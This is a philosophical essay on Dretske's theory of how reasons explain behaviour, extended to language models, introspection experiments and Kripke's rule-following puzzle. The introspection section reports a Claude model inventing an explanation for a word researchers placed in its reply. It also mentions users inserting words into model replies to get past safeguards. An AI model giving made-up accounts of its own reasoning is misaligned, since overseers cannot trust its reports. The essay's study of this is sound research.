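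Dretske held that the signal thereby acquires the function of indicating foul-tasting butterflies, and that it represents whatever it has the function of indicating. The signal can now fail to perform this function. The viceroy, which the example treats as harmless, looks like a monarch, and if one sets off the signal, the bird turns away from a good meal. It then has a motivating reason for turning away but no justifying reason. Dretske counted the signal as a simple belief, borrowing Frank Ramsey's idea of a belief as a map by which we steer. He identified a basic desire with an animal's tendency to form such connections when a movement has a certain result. The bird's desire to avoid the taste, for example, would be its tendency to learn whatever movements spare it the taste.

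This allowed Dretske to say what content explains. The triggering cause of a movement sets it off, while the structuring cause is whatever made the system respond to that trigger with that movement. In Lockery and Stich's illustration, a friend's garage door opens by itself on a warm day because the heat bends a strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. We could describe every step and still not know why anyone connected a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the friend wanted to cool the house, let the dog out, or play a joke. Dretske's own example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* is a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Similarly, a monarch's arrival triggers the bird's turn, but the structuring cause is what the signal indicated while the bird was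 learning.

Dretske also held that behaviour is the whole process in which an internal state causes a movement, so if someone pushes the bird off its perch, its movement isn't part of its behaviour. When the bird turns away, a physiologist can explain the movement by tracing the nerve impulses that led to it. Someone who asks why the bird turned away is asking why its internal state produces turning rather than pecking, and the answer depends on what happened to the bird earlier. Dretske concluded that the two explanations do not compete, because they explain different things.

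Lockery and Stich compared this account with what neurobiologists knew in the 1980s, mostly from a sea slug called *Aplysia*. The slug pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Experimenters shocked the slug's tail when one sensory nerve cell in the siphon was active. Afterwards that cell produced a stronger withdrawal, but a siphon cell whose activity they had not paired with the shock did not. The shock came whatever the slug did, whereas the bird learns from the results of its own pecking. But in both cases, an internal state gains control of a movement because of what it correlates with. The slug's learning strengthened an existing connection rather than creating one, which is compatible with Dretske's account as long as indication explains which connection grew stronger.

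### What the signal is about

The bird's past may not settle what its signal is about. Suppose that while it was learning, it also ate a viceroy or two and a monarch that contained no poison. The signal then occurred with foul monarchs, with monarchs in general, and with monarchs and viceroys taken together. Dretske's rule is that the signal represents whichever condition explains its connection to the movement. Lockery and Stich take this to be the presence of foul monarchs, since only foul monarchs punished the bird, and they think this is the wrong answer. Imagine a rat that sometimes gets food for pressing a lever when a light flashes, and never gets it otherwise. By the same rule, the rat's internal state would represent only the flashes that led to food. But the rat cannot tell these flashes from the others and keeps pressing at all of them, so it seems to have learned about the light.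 If we say instead that a signal represents everything that sets it off, the bird's signal is about viceroys too, and the bird never makes a mistake.

The strict definition of indication makes this worse. If viceroys were around while the bird was learning, the signal did not guarantee a monarch or a foul-tasting butterfly, so strictly speaking it indicated neither. Dretske could reply that the bird learned in a wood without viceroys and met them only later. A viceroy would then set off a false signal, but it would still be unclear whether the signal meant a monarch or an orange butterfly that tastes foul.

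For a bird, this vagueness may be acceptable. Its past still makes the signal about certain butterflies rather than moths or hawks, and the bird may never need a finer distinction. People's beliefs are often much more precise. Oedipus believed it would be good to marry Jocasta, but he did not believe it would be good to marry his mother. A man can believe his wife's ring holds a diamond without knowing how to tell a diamond from a fake. Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske's account is a poor model of human belief, though it may describe something real and important in animals.

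### Is the past idle once the wiring is done?

Dretske's critics have mostly attacked the claim that content explains behaviour. Kim (1991), in *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior*, groups Dretske with Davidson because both held that reasons make sense of what we do by causing it. Kim has argued more generally that we should not accept two complete and independent explanations of the same thing. Ludwig applies this principle to structuring causes. A physiologist can explain how the taste altered the connections in the bird's brain, just as she can explain how those connections move its wings now. If so, Dretske has only moved the competition between psychological and physiological explanations back to the time of learning.

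One possible reply is that an animal's wiring can causally depend on what a signal goes along with. In the sea slug, two cells of the same kind ended up with different connections because only one was active along with the shock. The chemistry explains how this pairing strengthened that cell's connection, but it doesn't make the pairing irrelevant.

This defends the causal role of indication, but Dretske needed to defend the causal role of content. Ludwig's main objection is that the signal acquires its content too late to explain why it came to make the animal turn away. The signal first indicates foul butterflies, then comes to make the animal turn away, and only as a result acquires the function of indicating them.

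He supports this with an argument. By Dretske's definition, "the signal represents foul butterflies" means, roughly, that the signal causes some movement because it indicated foul butterflies. If content explains behaviour, the fact that the signal represents foul butterflies should explain why it causes the bird to turn away, and therefore why it causes some movement. But the signal causes some movement because it indicated foul butterflies, and the fact that this explanation is correct is not a further cause of the movement. Dretske could avoid the problem by saying that a state represents whatever it indicated in the past. But nearly everything that lasts has indicated something, so nearly everything would then have content.

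When Ludwig presented this objection at a conference in 1991, Dretske replied that content can be relevant by pointing to the features that were causally responsible. Ludwig answers that we might as well mention those features directly. But explanations that identify a cause indirectly are common and useful. When we call a mark on someone's arm a burn, we convey that heat caused it, even though its being a burn did not cause it. Similarly, saying that the bird takes the butterfly to be foul tells us what sort of past led it to turn away. If this is all that content does, however, Dretske has not met his own standard, because past indication, rather than content, made the causal difference.

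Lockery and Stich note that a full account of the circuitry would not tell us why one rat presses a lever when the light goes on and its identical twin does not. Those two rats have different circuits because they were trained differently. But a copy of the trained bird made by lightning would have the same circuits as the original and turn away from the same butterflies. Dretske can accept this, because the same movement can have different explanations. Two garage doors may open at the same temperature, one because its owner wanted to cool the house and the other because an electrician mixed up the wires.

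Ludwig thinks that we don't care about such differences when we explain actions. He says that if we knew someone had existed for only five minutes, we would still be comfortable citing her reasons for what she did. His case doesn't depend on this, and it won't persuade anyone who already denies that Swampman has thoughts. But it does show how odd it would be if every question about someone's reasons were a question about how she was trained.

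Figdor (2003), in *Can mental representations be triggering causes?*, reports another complaint. Many critics objected that Dretske explained why a type of belief causes a type of movement, but not how content matters each time a belief causes a particular movement. Figdor argues that he could do better by extending his metaphysics of behaviour to beliefs themselves. The gap matters for Davidson's question of which reason someone acted on. Joan has been keeping promises and enjoying fresh air for decades, so both of her reasons for pruning may have structuring causes. We can't tell from these causes which reason took her outside this morning, because that depends on which state triggered her going.

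Human beliefs also have no fixed connection to a movement. In Ludwig's example, believing that you have insulted me may lead me to hit you, plan your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. If learning connected the belief to one of these responses, the belief's content could not explain the others. Dretske might say that learning gives a belief a general role in guiding behaviour. But then a reward for one particular movement is no longer a good model of how the belief gets its content, and Ludwig doubts that any other model would work. *Content, intention, and explanation* raises a related problem about what makes a series of movements coherent. In some cases each step puts the animal in the situation that triggers the next, but not all coherent behaviour works like this.

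### Retraining the bird

Suppose the milkweed in the bird's valley dies out and the monarchs there begin to feed on a plant with no poison. The bird, short of food, eats one and finds it good. After several more such meals, the orange signal makes the bird strike instead of turn away. The same butterflies still set off the same brain state, but that state now guides a different movement because it indicates something good to eat.

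A signal can come to cause a new movement without gaining a new content. If an experimenter had rewarded the bird for hopping to a perch whenever it saw a foul monarch, the signal would have gained a new use, but foul monarchs would explain that use too. In the valley without milkweed, a different fact about the butterflies explains the signal's connection to striking.

Whether the signal keeps its old function is less clear. The signal once gained control of a movement because it indicated foul butterflies, and nothing later can change that. If that history were enough to preserve the function, the retrained bird would swoop on a butterfly while its brain signalled both that the butterfly was foul and that it was food.

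Peter Godfrey-Smith's "modern history" view of biological functions avoids this, because it says a trait's functions are the effects that explain why natural selection has recently maintained it. So a trait can lose a function and still remain, as the penguin's flippers lost the function of flight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that selection can maintain a trait even when every member of a species has it, by removing harmful new mutations.

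Godfrey-Smith was writing about natural selection, so using his view here means treating reward and punishment as a similar process. Several defenders of teleosemantics already do this. The signal's function then depends on the rewards and punishments that have recently maintained its connection to a movement. The signal used to mean that a foul butterfly was there, and it now means that food is there. This change isn't retroactive, because the good meals don't alter what the signal meant when the bird was still turning away. If the bird turned away from a poison-free monarch the day before it first tasted one, it was still making a mistake.

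A historical theory can therefore allow a thought to move far from its origin, but its defenders have to say how recent the relevant history must be. After the bird's second good meal, there may be no fact about whether the signal still means something foul. Also, if the bird spends a winter without seeing a monarch, no recent reward or punishment maintains the connection. The same problem arises for selection when there is no variation for it to work on. The encyclopedia reports Schwartz's 1999 suggestion that a trait keeps its function during such a period if it is still useful. The bird's signal could keep its content through the winter on the same grounds. This seems sensible, but it makes content depend partly on whether the signal is useful now, which is not a fact about the past.

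### Whether agency requires learning

Dretske thought that a bird that avoided monarch butterflies from birth would not be acting for reasons, because it had not learned to avoid them. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, defends the similar thesis that there is no agency without learning. Räz argues that an agent must control what it does, that control requires the mechanism behind its actions to be its own, and that it can make the mechanism its own only by learning.

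To support this, Räz describes a simple program playing a game in which an attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and the program must move the same way to block the attack. It starts by choosing at random, and each successful block makes it more likely to respond to that arrow the same way again. Räz compares it with a program whose designers gave it the right responses from the start and with one that always chooses at random. Unlike theirs, the learner's responses come from its own dealings with the attacker. Räz calls its later moves very rudimentary actions, though he admits that the designers also chose its learning rule. In a version of the game where the arrows reverse their meaning after 250 rounds, the learner has to retrain, as the bird did. Learners that gradually forget their past recover faster from the reversal, but their best performance is worse.

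The comparison supports the thesis less than it seems to. Nobody controls a bird that avoids monarchs from birth, since natural selection shaped its brain and has no desires. So the natural reason for denying that the program with built-in responses has control, that its designers have it instead, doesn't apply to the bird. On the teleosemantic view, the bird's signal can also have content, just as the frog's can. Dennett (1991), in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, pressed Dretske on this point. As Butlin (2022) puts the objection in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, it isn't clear why learning, rather than evolution or design, has to connect an animal's states to its circumstances and movements.

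One reply is that plants and thermostats would otherwise be agents. The scarlet gilia, a plant Dretske discussed, has flowers that change colour in midsummer, so some internal state must track the season and cause the change. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying on its own and adds that an agent may need some independence from the information that went into its original form. He then grants Dretske the point for the sake of argument. But we could exclude the gilia in other ways, for example by requiring an agent to be able to choose between several ways of getting what it wants. An animal born with that ability would be a much more plausible agent than a plant, even before it had learned anything.

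Butlin also argues that the kind of learning Dretske describes isn't enough for agency. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned from labelled pictures to give the label "panda" when its internal activity had a pattern that correlates with pandas. It meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Butlin compares it with a program that learned to play Atari games. The program's moves affected what it saw next, and it learned to make some that earned no points immediately but led to points later. He proposes that an agent's learning must be sensitive to such consequences. The bird's lesson about monarchs might not pass this test on its own, since it involves one peck and one taste, though birds presumably learn longer sequences too. Butlin thinks that a system that meets his condition remains an agent after it stops learning, because its past learning still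 explains what it does. By the same reasoning, a bird too old to learn anything new could still turn away from a monarch for a reason.

Even if agency doesn't require learning, Dretske's account helps with a question Davidson left open, which is what it is for a reason to cause an action "in the right way". The content of the climber's thought mattered, since it frightened him and the fear loosened his grip. But he hadn't learned to respond to that thought by loosening his grip as a way of getting what he wanted. The bird's signal causes it to turn away because turning away has spared it a foul taste in the past. So there is a sense in which the bird's movement is a response to the reason and not just an effect of it, at least for habits that animals learn through reward and punishment.

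*Dretske and the causality of reasons* rejects the whole approach, arguing that reasons are not causes in the narrow sense. In English, we say both that a thermostat turned on the furnace because the room got cold and that a duke stood up because the queen came in. Dutch uses *doordat* for the thermostat and *aangezien* for the duke, and neither word can replace the other. This is good evidence that people recognise two kinds of explanation, but it doesn't answer Davidson, because the duke might have two reasons to stand up and act on only one of them.

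Joan's pruning to keep her promise is harder for Dretske to explain than the bird's habit. She made the promise once, and nobody had trained her to prune trees when she thought of it. She knew what a promise was and what orchards need, and worked out what to do. Learning probably gave her the concepts she needed, but that is different from reward having connected her belief about the promise to the movements of pruning.

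## The language model and its training

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns almost entirely from text, whereas the bird in Dretske's example learned about monarchs by eating them. In pre-training, developers have the model predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and a program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, to improve its predictions. In later training, often called fine-tuning, people or other AI systems typically rate the model's answers, and further adjustments make highly rated answers more likely.

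Pre-training connects the model to the people who wrote the text, and through them to whatever they were writing about. It also shapes the model's internal states, which may acquire functions as a result. Later training adds an evaluation of each answer, which may depend on how things are in the world. Philosophers disagree about whether any of this is enough for content, and they are often asking different questions. Some ask whether the model's words are about anything, and others ask whether its internal states are. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) give the example of someone who reads French aloud without knowing the language. He certainly has beliefs and desires, but whether the sentences mean anything when he says them is a separate question.

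### Words that come with a past

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) adapts an example of Putnam's. Ants at a picnic happen to trace the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a friend the same sentence. All he knows about Peano comes from one short article, which wrongly credited Peano with Gödel's proof. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano. As in Kripke's example of Gödel and Schmidt, the name refers to Peano because of the chain of speakers who passed it on to Luke, even though his one substantial belief about Peano is really true of Gödel.

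Suppose a language model trains on the same article and produces the same sentence. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the forms of words cannot learn what they mean, because the arrangement of symbols doesn't determine what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the model's training text consists of words with histories, not bare forms, and that those histories lead to Peano whether or not the model has access to them. Luke has no access to those histories either.

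On this view, whether a model can refer depends on whether it belongs to the community of speakers who use the name. Kripke's chains depend on speakers' intentions, and a model may have none. Mandelkern and Linzen think an implicit intention would be enough, since young children refer to things without thinking about reference, but they leave open whether a model could have one. They end with the example of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns to exchange messages through a screen. Most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. His case is good evidence that isolation doesn't prevent reference, but because he is a human being who wants to get out, it is much weaker evidence that a system without wants or intentions can refer.

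Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that a model's words can refer derivatively, through a suitable causal chain linking them to original uses of those words. On their account, even a crude program that chooses each word from the previous few can produce meaningful text. Similarly, a photocopy of a letter about Peano is also about Peano, but nobody concludes that the photocopier has thoughts about him. So the history of a model's words might settle what they refer to without giving the model any reasons.

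### Whether prediction concerns the world

According to Grindrod's *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) sets two conditions on a model's internal states. A state must carry information about a thing through some causal link, and the system must have acquired, through its history, a function that involves the world. A model can meet the first condition through text, since our own links to Aristotle also run through text and testimony. The second is harder to meet, because pre-training rewards predicting words, which seems to concern only how words relate to each other. Butlin argued on these grounds in 2021 that the output of such models had no meaning, though Grindrod reports that Butlin has since modified his position.

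Grindrod supports the worry by imagining a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression stands for anything. The model would probably learn to continue the text very well. So learning to predict text does not by itself give a model a function that involves the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model could acquire such a function in three ways. Raters may reward it for producing true answers. A prompt that contains a worked example may set a standard of correctness for the task. And in a narrow domain such as tic-tac-toe, the training text may contain enough recorded games for the model to learn the rules.

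Grindrod objects that later training is too marginal to give a model content it would otherwise lack. Models owe most of their abilities to pre-training, and GPT-3 beat earlier fine-tuned models on a range of tasks without any fine-tuning. But teleosemantics ties content to function rather than ability, and a few foul-tasting butterflies were enough to give the bird's signal a new function. The raters pose a more serious problem, because they reward the answers they believe to be true. If they all share a mistake, training will favour it. The function of the resulting states may then be to produce answers that raters approve of, which would depend on the facts only as far as the raters know them.

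Goldstein and Levinstein think that pre-training can already meet the historical condition. They describe it as a kind of artificial selection, in which parameter settings that reduce errors tend to persist, much as traits that help an animal survive tend to persist. Unlike mutations, the adjustments are not random, but they think this makes no difference because either process provides a standard of success and failure. They add that keeping track of the world may be a good way to predict words. For example, a model could better predict the text of a physics textbook if it had some grasp of physics.

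Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without describing the board or the rules. A second program learned to work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, and was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers altered this activity to correspond to a different position, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. So the pattern the second program had found played a part in the model's predictions.

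This is strong evidence that a model can do more than memorise sequences, but it doesn't settle what the states are about. They may represent squares and discs, or just a complicated pattern in lists of moves. A program could generate the same lists from the rules without anyone setting out a board, and the training would be exactly the same. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that the rules of Othello are in effect a kind of grammar. Similarly, the bird's learning did not settle whether the signal was about monarchs or only about foul ones.

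### Adapting theories made for people

A model's words might mean something even if its internal states lack content. Grindrod argues for this using theories of language rather than theories of thought. People who use words rely on a language that already exists, and so does a model. He applies Evans's account of names, which distinguishes the "producers" of a naming practice, whose dealings with a person or thing keep the name referring to it, from those who merely use the name. On this account, a model can use "Birmingham" meaningfully but cannot be a producer. This division of labour seems reasonable, though it makes the model's words depend on speakers whose own thoughts have content in some other way.

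In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) propose changing the theories instead. They imagine Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a program called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the calculations, but they don't answer her question. It also tells her that SmartCredit learned from millions of old cases by adjusting itself to match the scores human assessors had given. With different training data, the same initial network might have learned to estimate people's political affiliation.

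Lucie's question therefore seems to call for a historical answer. But philosophers have described the relevant history in human terms, with people naming things and intending to follow earlier speakers. Cappelen and Dever want to keep the idea that outside connections fix content, but replace these human details with more abstract conditions that a program could also meet. Mandelkern and Linzen doubt that this is necessary, since they think the existing theories may already fit language models. Revising a theory also risks loosening it just so that machines meet it. Cappelen and Dever accept that such changes need a guiding principle, and they suggest favouring the account of content that gives interpreters the most knowledge.

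### What the present structure can settle

A structural theorist can leave the training aside and look at how the model works now. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, a few examples matching the names of reddish colours to numerical colour codes. The model could then match names and codes for blues. The relations between its colour states apparently resembled the relations between colours. But, as Goldstein and Levinstein admit, other sets of things could stand in the same relations, so structure alone may not determine what the states are about.

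Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise this problem for the bolder claim that models are converging on the structure of reality. Some researchers suggested this after finding that the internal states of different models become more alike in structure as the models grow. Landau and Keren reply that even if two systems organise information in the same way, this does not determine what either system represents. The finding is also in doubt. They report that much of the similarity disappeared when Gröger and colleagues corrected for the larger number of chance matches in larger models.

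Landau and Keren look for a better answer in Nicholas Shea's work, which ties content to functions but allows these to come from learning or design as well as evolution. Shea thinks that Swampman would have no settled content at first but could gain it by learning from feedback. A trained model has already learned from feedback, so it is better placed to have settled content than Swampman is on his first day. Shea's approach also requires researchers to find out which parts of the model use a state and what they use it for, and measurements of overall similarity cannot reveal this.

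Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent something. The state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables the system to behave robustly in relation to the thing, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind this behaviour. A map of Toronto meets these conditions when someone uses it to navigate, but not when someone uses it to soak up milk. None of these conditions involves the system's history. Yetman argues that some of what language models do depends on representations, and sees growing agreement among philosophers that explanations that appeal to representations are useful. However, he stays neutral on whether the models' representations concern the world or only features of text, the question that divides the other theories.

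### A feature that gains a new use

Suppose that in pre-training a model develops an internal feature, a recurring pattern of activity, that appears when a passage describes a poisonous mushroom such as the death cap. The feature helps the model predict words such as "liver" and "fatal". In later training, raters give lower scores to answers that don't warn people who ask about eating such a mushroom. The feature now causes the model to produce warnings.

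On Goldstein and Levinstein's approach, the feature was plausibly about poisonous mushrooms from the beginning, because it reduced errors by tracking them. Later training gave that content a new use. Someone who thinks prediction concerns only words will say that the feature at first indicated, at most, which words were likely to come next, and that it came to be about poisonous mushrooms only when raters rewarded warnings about them. This would be a change of content rather than retroactive fixing.

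Suppose the raters are so cautious that they demand a warning about every wild mushroom, and the feature comes to respond to harmless chanterelles as well. On the modern history view, which looks to whatever has recently maintained a state's role, the feature may now be about wild mushrooms in general. Its response to a passage about chanterelles would then be correct, though it would have been an error before the later training. If the developers stop changing the parameters when they release the model, nothing maintains the feature's role after that, so a defender of the view would have to count the last round of training as the relevant history, however long ago it was.

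Mandelkern and Linzen's argument concerns what the words "death cap" refer to, not what the feature is about. The words refer to the same mushroom before and after the later training because they come from the same speakers. Cappelen and Dever's approach could apply to the feature, but they would need to decide whether later training preserves its original connection to mushrooms or replaces it. A structural theorist's answer depends on which present relations matter. If content depends on how the feature relates to the model's other features, it may have stayed the same, but if it depends on what the feature causes, it has probably changed. Someone who accepts Bender and Koller's argument will find no content about mushrooms at either stage, because a rating is just one more number that leads to adjustments. An engineer could record every adjustment and still not know which answer is right,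 because the theories differ on which adjustments matter.

### Asking a model whether it meant what it said

If a model has states with content, it could answer questions about them convincingly without any access to them, because its training text is full of people describing their own thoughts. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to get around this problem by altering the internal states of Anthropic's Claude models and looking for effects on what the models reported. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes these experiments, which were first published in October 2025.

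In one experiment, researchers showed a model a sentence and asked which word came to mind. Before it could answer, they placed a randomly chosen word, such as "bread", in its reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The model typically answered that it was an accident. It could have reached this answer by working out at that point what it would have said, or by drawing on the states it was in before the word appeared.

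To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers constructed a pattern of activity for "bread" by recording the model's activity just before it answered a request to talk about bread and subtracting its average activity for other words. They then repeated the trial, adding this pattern while the model processed the sentence, before it reached the placed word. The model then tended to answer that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up an explanation of how the word had come to mind.

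The researchers tested 50 pairs of sentences and words. As a control, they added the pattern for an unrelated word to see whether any interference would have the same effect. Adding the right pattern only after the placed word did not produce a similar effect. They also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence correctly. Lindsey reports the rates in graphs rather than as a single percentage. The graphs show a significant fall in disavowals when the researchers altered layers slightly past the middle of Claude Opus 4.1. This model and Claude Opus 4 showed the largest falls, though many of the others showed some effect. The comparison between models uses the layer and strength that worked best for each, so it shows how large the effect can be rather than how often it would occur in ordinary use.

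The experiment has other limits. Lindsey used a single form of prompt, and models never undergo this sort of interference in training. He also warns that a pattern may mean something to the model besides the intended word. Perhaps the pattern made the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" looked like a natural answer. The model's ability to copy the sentence does not rule this out. Lindsey suggests that a fairly simple mechanism could be checking whether a word fits the model's earlier activity. Such a mechanism would be useful because users sometimes place words in a model's reply to get around its safeguards.

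The follow-up studies of 2026 mostly concern a different test, in which researchers add a pattern and ask the model whether it detects an "injected thought". Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the thought about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions, and it never reported one when there was none. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that another model, Gemma3-27B, had an average detection rate of 38.2 per cent across 500 concepts but never detected 63 of them. The closest study to the placed-word experiment is *Latent Introspection* (2026), which altered only the states a model had stored from earlier in the conversation. This barely affected the model's answers until the researchers gave it a document explaining how it might have access to such states. The model then detected 39.9 per cent of the alterations, with false alarms in 0.8 per cent of cases.

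Critics mostly accept that models detect something, but question what it is. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect an oddity without reliably identifying the added concept. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether a model represents its own states at all or merely detects and reports irregularities. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models cannot reliably tell interference with their internal states from a change in their input. The same doubt applies when a model answers that the placed word "bread" was an accident, since it may have detected only that the word doesn't fit what came before.

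The experiment still shows that a model's report of what it meant can depend on its earlier internal states, not just on the words in front of it. It also shows that such a report can be false. The researchers put "bread" in the reply, so no earlier state of the model, natural or added, caused the word to appear. Even if the added pattern amounted to an intention to say "bread", the word didn't come from that intention. Similarly, Davidson's driver needed to signal, but he raised his arm to wave to a friend. The model's answer seems to depend on whether the word matches the state, not on whether the state caused the word.

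Even a correct report of an intention would not tell us the model's reason. A person who meant to say "bread" might have done so because the sentence reminded him of breakfast, or because he wanted to be funny. When the model explained why the word had come to mind, it made up a reason for a choice it had not made, as people sometimes do. Whether a model ever has a real reason to report depends on whether its states have content and whether it acts on them, and the experiment was not designed to test either.

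## The adder whose past answers fit two rules

A report of what someone meant can be true only if they meant something. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke questioned whether anyone ever means anything, setting out a puzzle he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* quotes him describing the puzzle as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke". Philosophers usually discuss it without settling whether Wittgenstein would have agreed.

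Imagine a woman who has done many additions, but only with numbers below 57. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

She answered 5 when asked for 2 + 3 and 12 when asked for 7 + 5. Quus gives the same results, and it would agree with plus even for 56 + 56. Every answer she has given fits both functions. They differ for the first time on the new question, where plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. Kripke calls the sceptic's suggestion "absolutely wild", but it is not logically impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* explains that Kripke therefore thinks some fact about her past use of the word must show that the suggestion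 is false.

The sceptic agrees that 68 and 57 make 125, but disputes which function the adder's word "plus" stood for. *Going on as one ought* uses Kripke's term "metalinguistic" for the kind of correctness in dispute, which depends on what the adder meant by "plus" as well as on the numbers.

Imagine that the investigator who knew everything about the world up to the day of Joan's promise also knows everything this woman has ever said, done, felt or thought, and has a complete map of the woman's brain. If the investigator still finds nothing that makes the woman's word mean plus rather than quus, it isn't because she is missing a fact. Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism About Rules*, stresses that this is why the sceptic's conclusion is about meaning itself and not only about our knowledge of it. If nothing settled what the woman meant last year, nothing settles what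 she means today. The same argument works for other words, as with Kripke's "tabair", which applies to any table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower and to any chair that is.

### Looking for the fact

Her past answers cannot settle which function she meant by "plus", since infinitely many functions agree with any finite list of sums. Kripke argues that a rule she had in mind would not settle it either. Suppose she once told herself to count out one heap of marbles, count out another, push them together and count the result. The sceptic can reinterpret "count" as easily as "plus". Perhaps she meant "quount", which is to count in the ordinary way unless the heap was made by joining two others, one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. A further instruction about how to count would itself need interpreting.

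More instructions would not help even if the adder had one for every sum. Reinikainen (2022), in *Meaning in time*, points to a footnote in which Kripke imagines having thought of the whole addition table, including the direction to reply 125 when asked for 68 + 57. If the adder had done the same, the sceptic could still ask how she meant that direction to be taken on this occasion. Reinikainen compares this with Lewis Carroll's story of a tortoise who accepts a set of premises but demands another premise before he will draw the conclusion. At some point a person has to act on an instruction without another instruction for how to follow it. Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein’s Challenge*, complains that people usually describe the puzzle as if it concerned only new kinds of cases, and the footnote shows that it does not.

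Kripke challenges the idea that meaning something is a special inner experience. He considers someone who calls up an image of green whenever she wants to use the word "green". The philosopher Nelson Goodman had invented the word "grue", which applies to green things up to a certain date and to blue things after it. An image formed before that date is as good a sample of grue as of green. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, draws the general lesson that whatever comes before the mind, whether a picture, a feeling or a sentence, does not fix how the person is to use it.

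On the most popular view, the woman meant addition because she was disposed to answer 125 if anyone asked her for 68 + 57. Kripke objects that her dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies, whereas addition has an answer for every pair of numbers. He also objects that she is disposed to make mistakes. If she tends to forget to carry, she will say 115, and if her answers determine what she means, she is correctly computing some other function. He adds that her disposition to correct herself does not solve this problem, since people sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones.

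Kripke's third objection is that a disposition concerns what she will say, not what she should say given what she meant. In his example, she writes an asterisk between pairs of numbers without meaning anything by it, and gives whatever answer comes into her head. If determinism is true, there is exactly one answer she would give for each pair, but none of these answers would be right or wrong.

Defenders of dispositions reply that salt is soluble even though it will not dissolve in water that is already full of salt. Similarly, the woman may be disposed to give sums even if tiredness or a short life gets in the way. Ginsborg accepts that this reply can deal with the first two objections. But it works only if the theorist can say which conditions are ideal without simply choosing those in which the woman gives the sum. Millikan raised the same difficulty for structural theories of Swampman's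 thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) adds that if the theory uses the woman's dispositions to conclude that she means plus, the sceptic can ask why that is the right way to get from dispositions to meanings, rather than a way that assigns her quus. This objection may prove too much, since one could raise it against any account of what anything consists in.

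A final option is to say that meaning addition is a basic kind of state that consists in nothing else. Kripke admitted that he could not refute this, but called it "desperate". His critics answer that he has no argument for expecting meaning to consist in something simpler. Ginsborg objects that someone who means addition usually gives sums, and a state about which we can say nothing further does not explain why.

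### Natural rules and selected ones

David Lewis thought the naive answer to Kripke was right, that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while "quadding" means doing something different. His answer rested on his view that some properties and functions are more natural than others, in that they mark real similarities. When a person's use of a word fits several candidate meanings about equally well, Lewis held, the word has the most natural of them.

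Ginsborg objects that if someone follows a rule to go on in the same way, the sceptic can again say that by "same" she meant "quame". This is a good objection to anyone who thinks the woman was following such a rule. But Lewis did not need her to follow it, or even to have thought of it, because on his view plus is more natural than quus whatever she thinks. His view also allows people to mean unnatural things. Readers of Kripke mean quus by "quus" because he defined it for them in words whose meanings are more ordinary.

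If Lewis is right, the woman's past only partly determines what she means. It narrows the candidates to those that fit her use, and a fact about the functions, which has nothing to do with her, then determines that she means plus. A structural theorist could say the same of her dispositions, so naturalness does not support the historical view over the structural one. Naturalness also doesn't answer Kripke's third objection, since the fact that one function is simpler than another doesn't explain why the woman should give its values.

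Millikan answers that objection by applying teleosemantics to rules. Male hoverflies hang in the air and dart after passing females, turning to intercept them rather than flying straight at them. Since females are much the same size and fly at much the same speed, a simple formula gives the turn. It equals the angle of the female's image on the male's retina, minus a tenth of the image's speed in degrees per second, plus or minus 180 degrees. If the image is at 60 degrees and moving at 100 degrees per second, for example, he must turn 130 degrees. Although the fly has no formula in its head, its nervous system conforms to this one, and that kind of nervous system spread because conforming got males to females.

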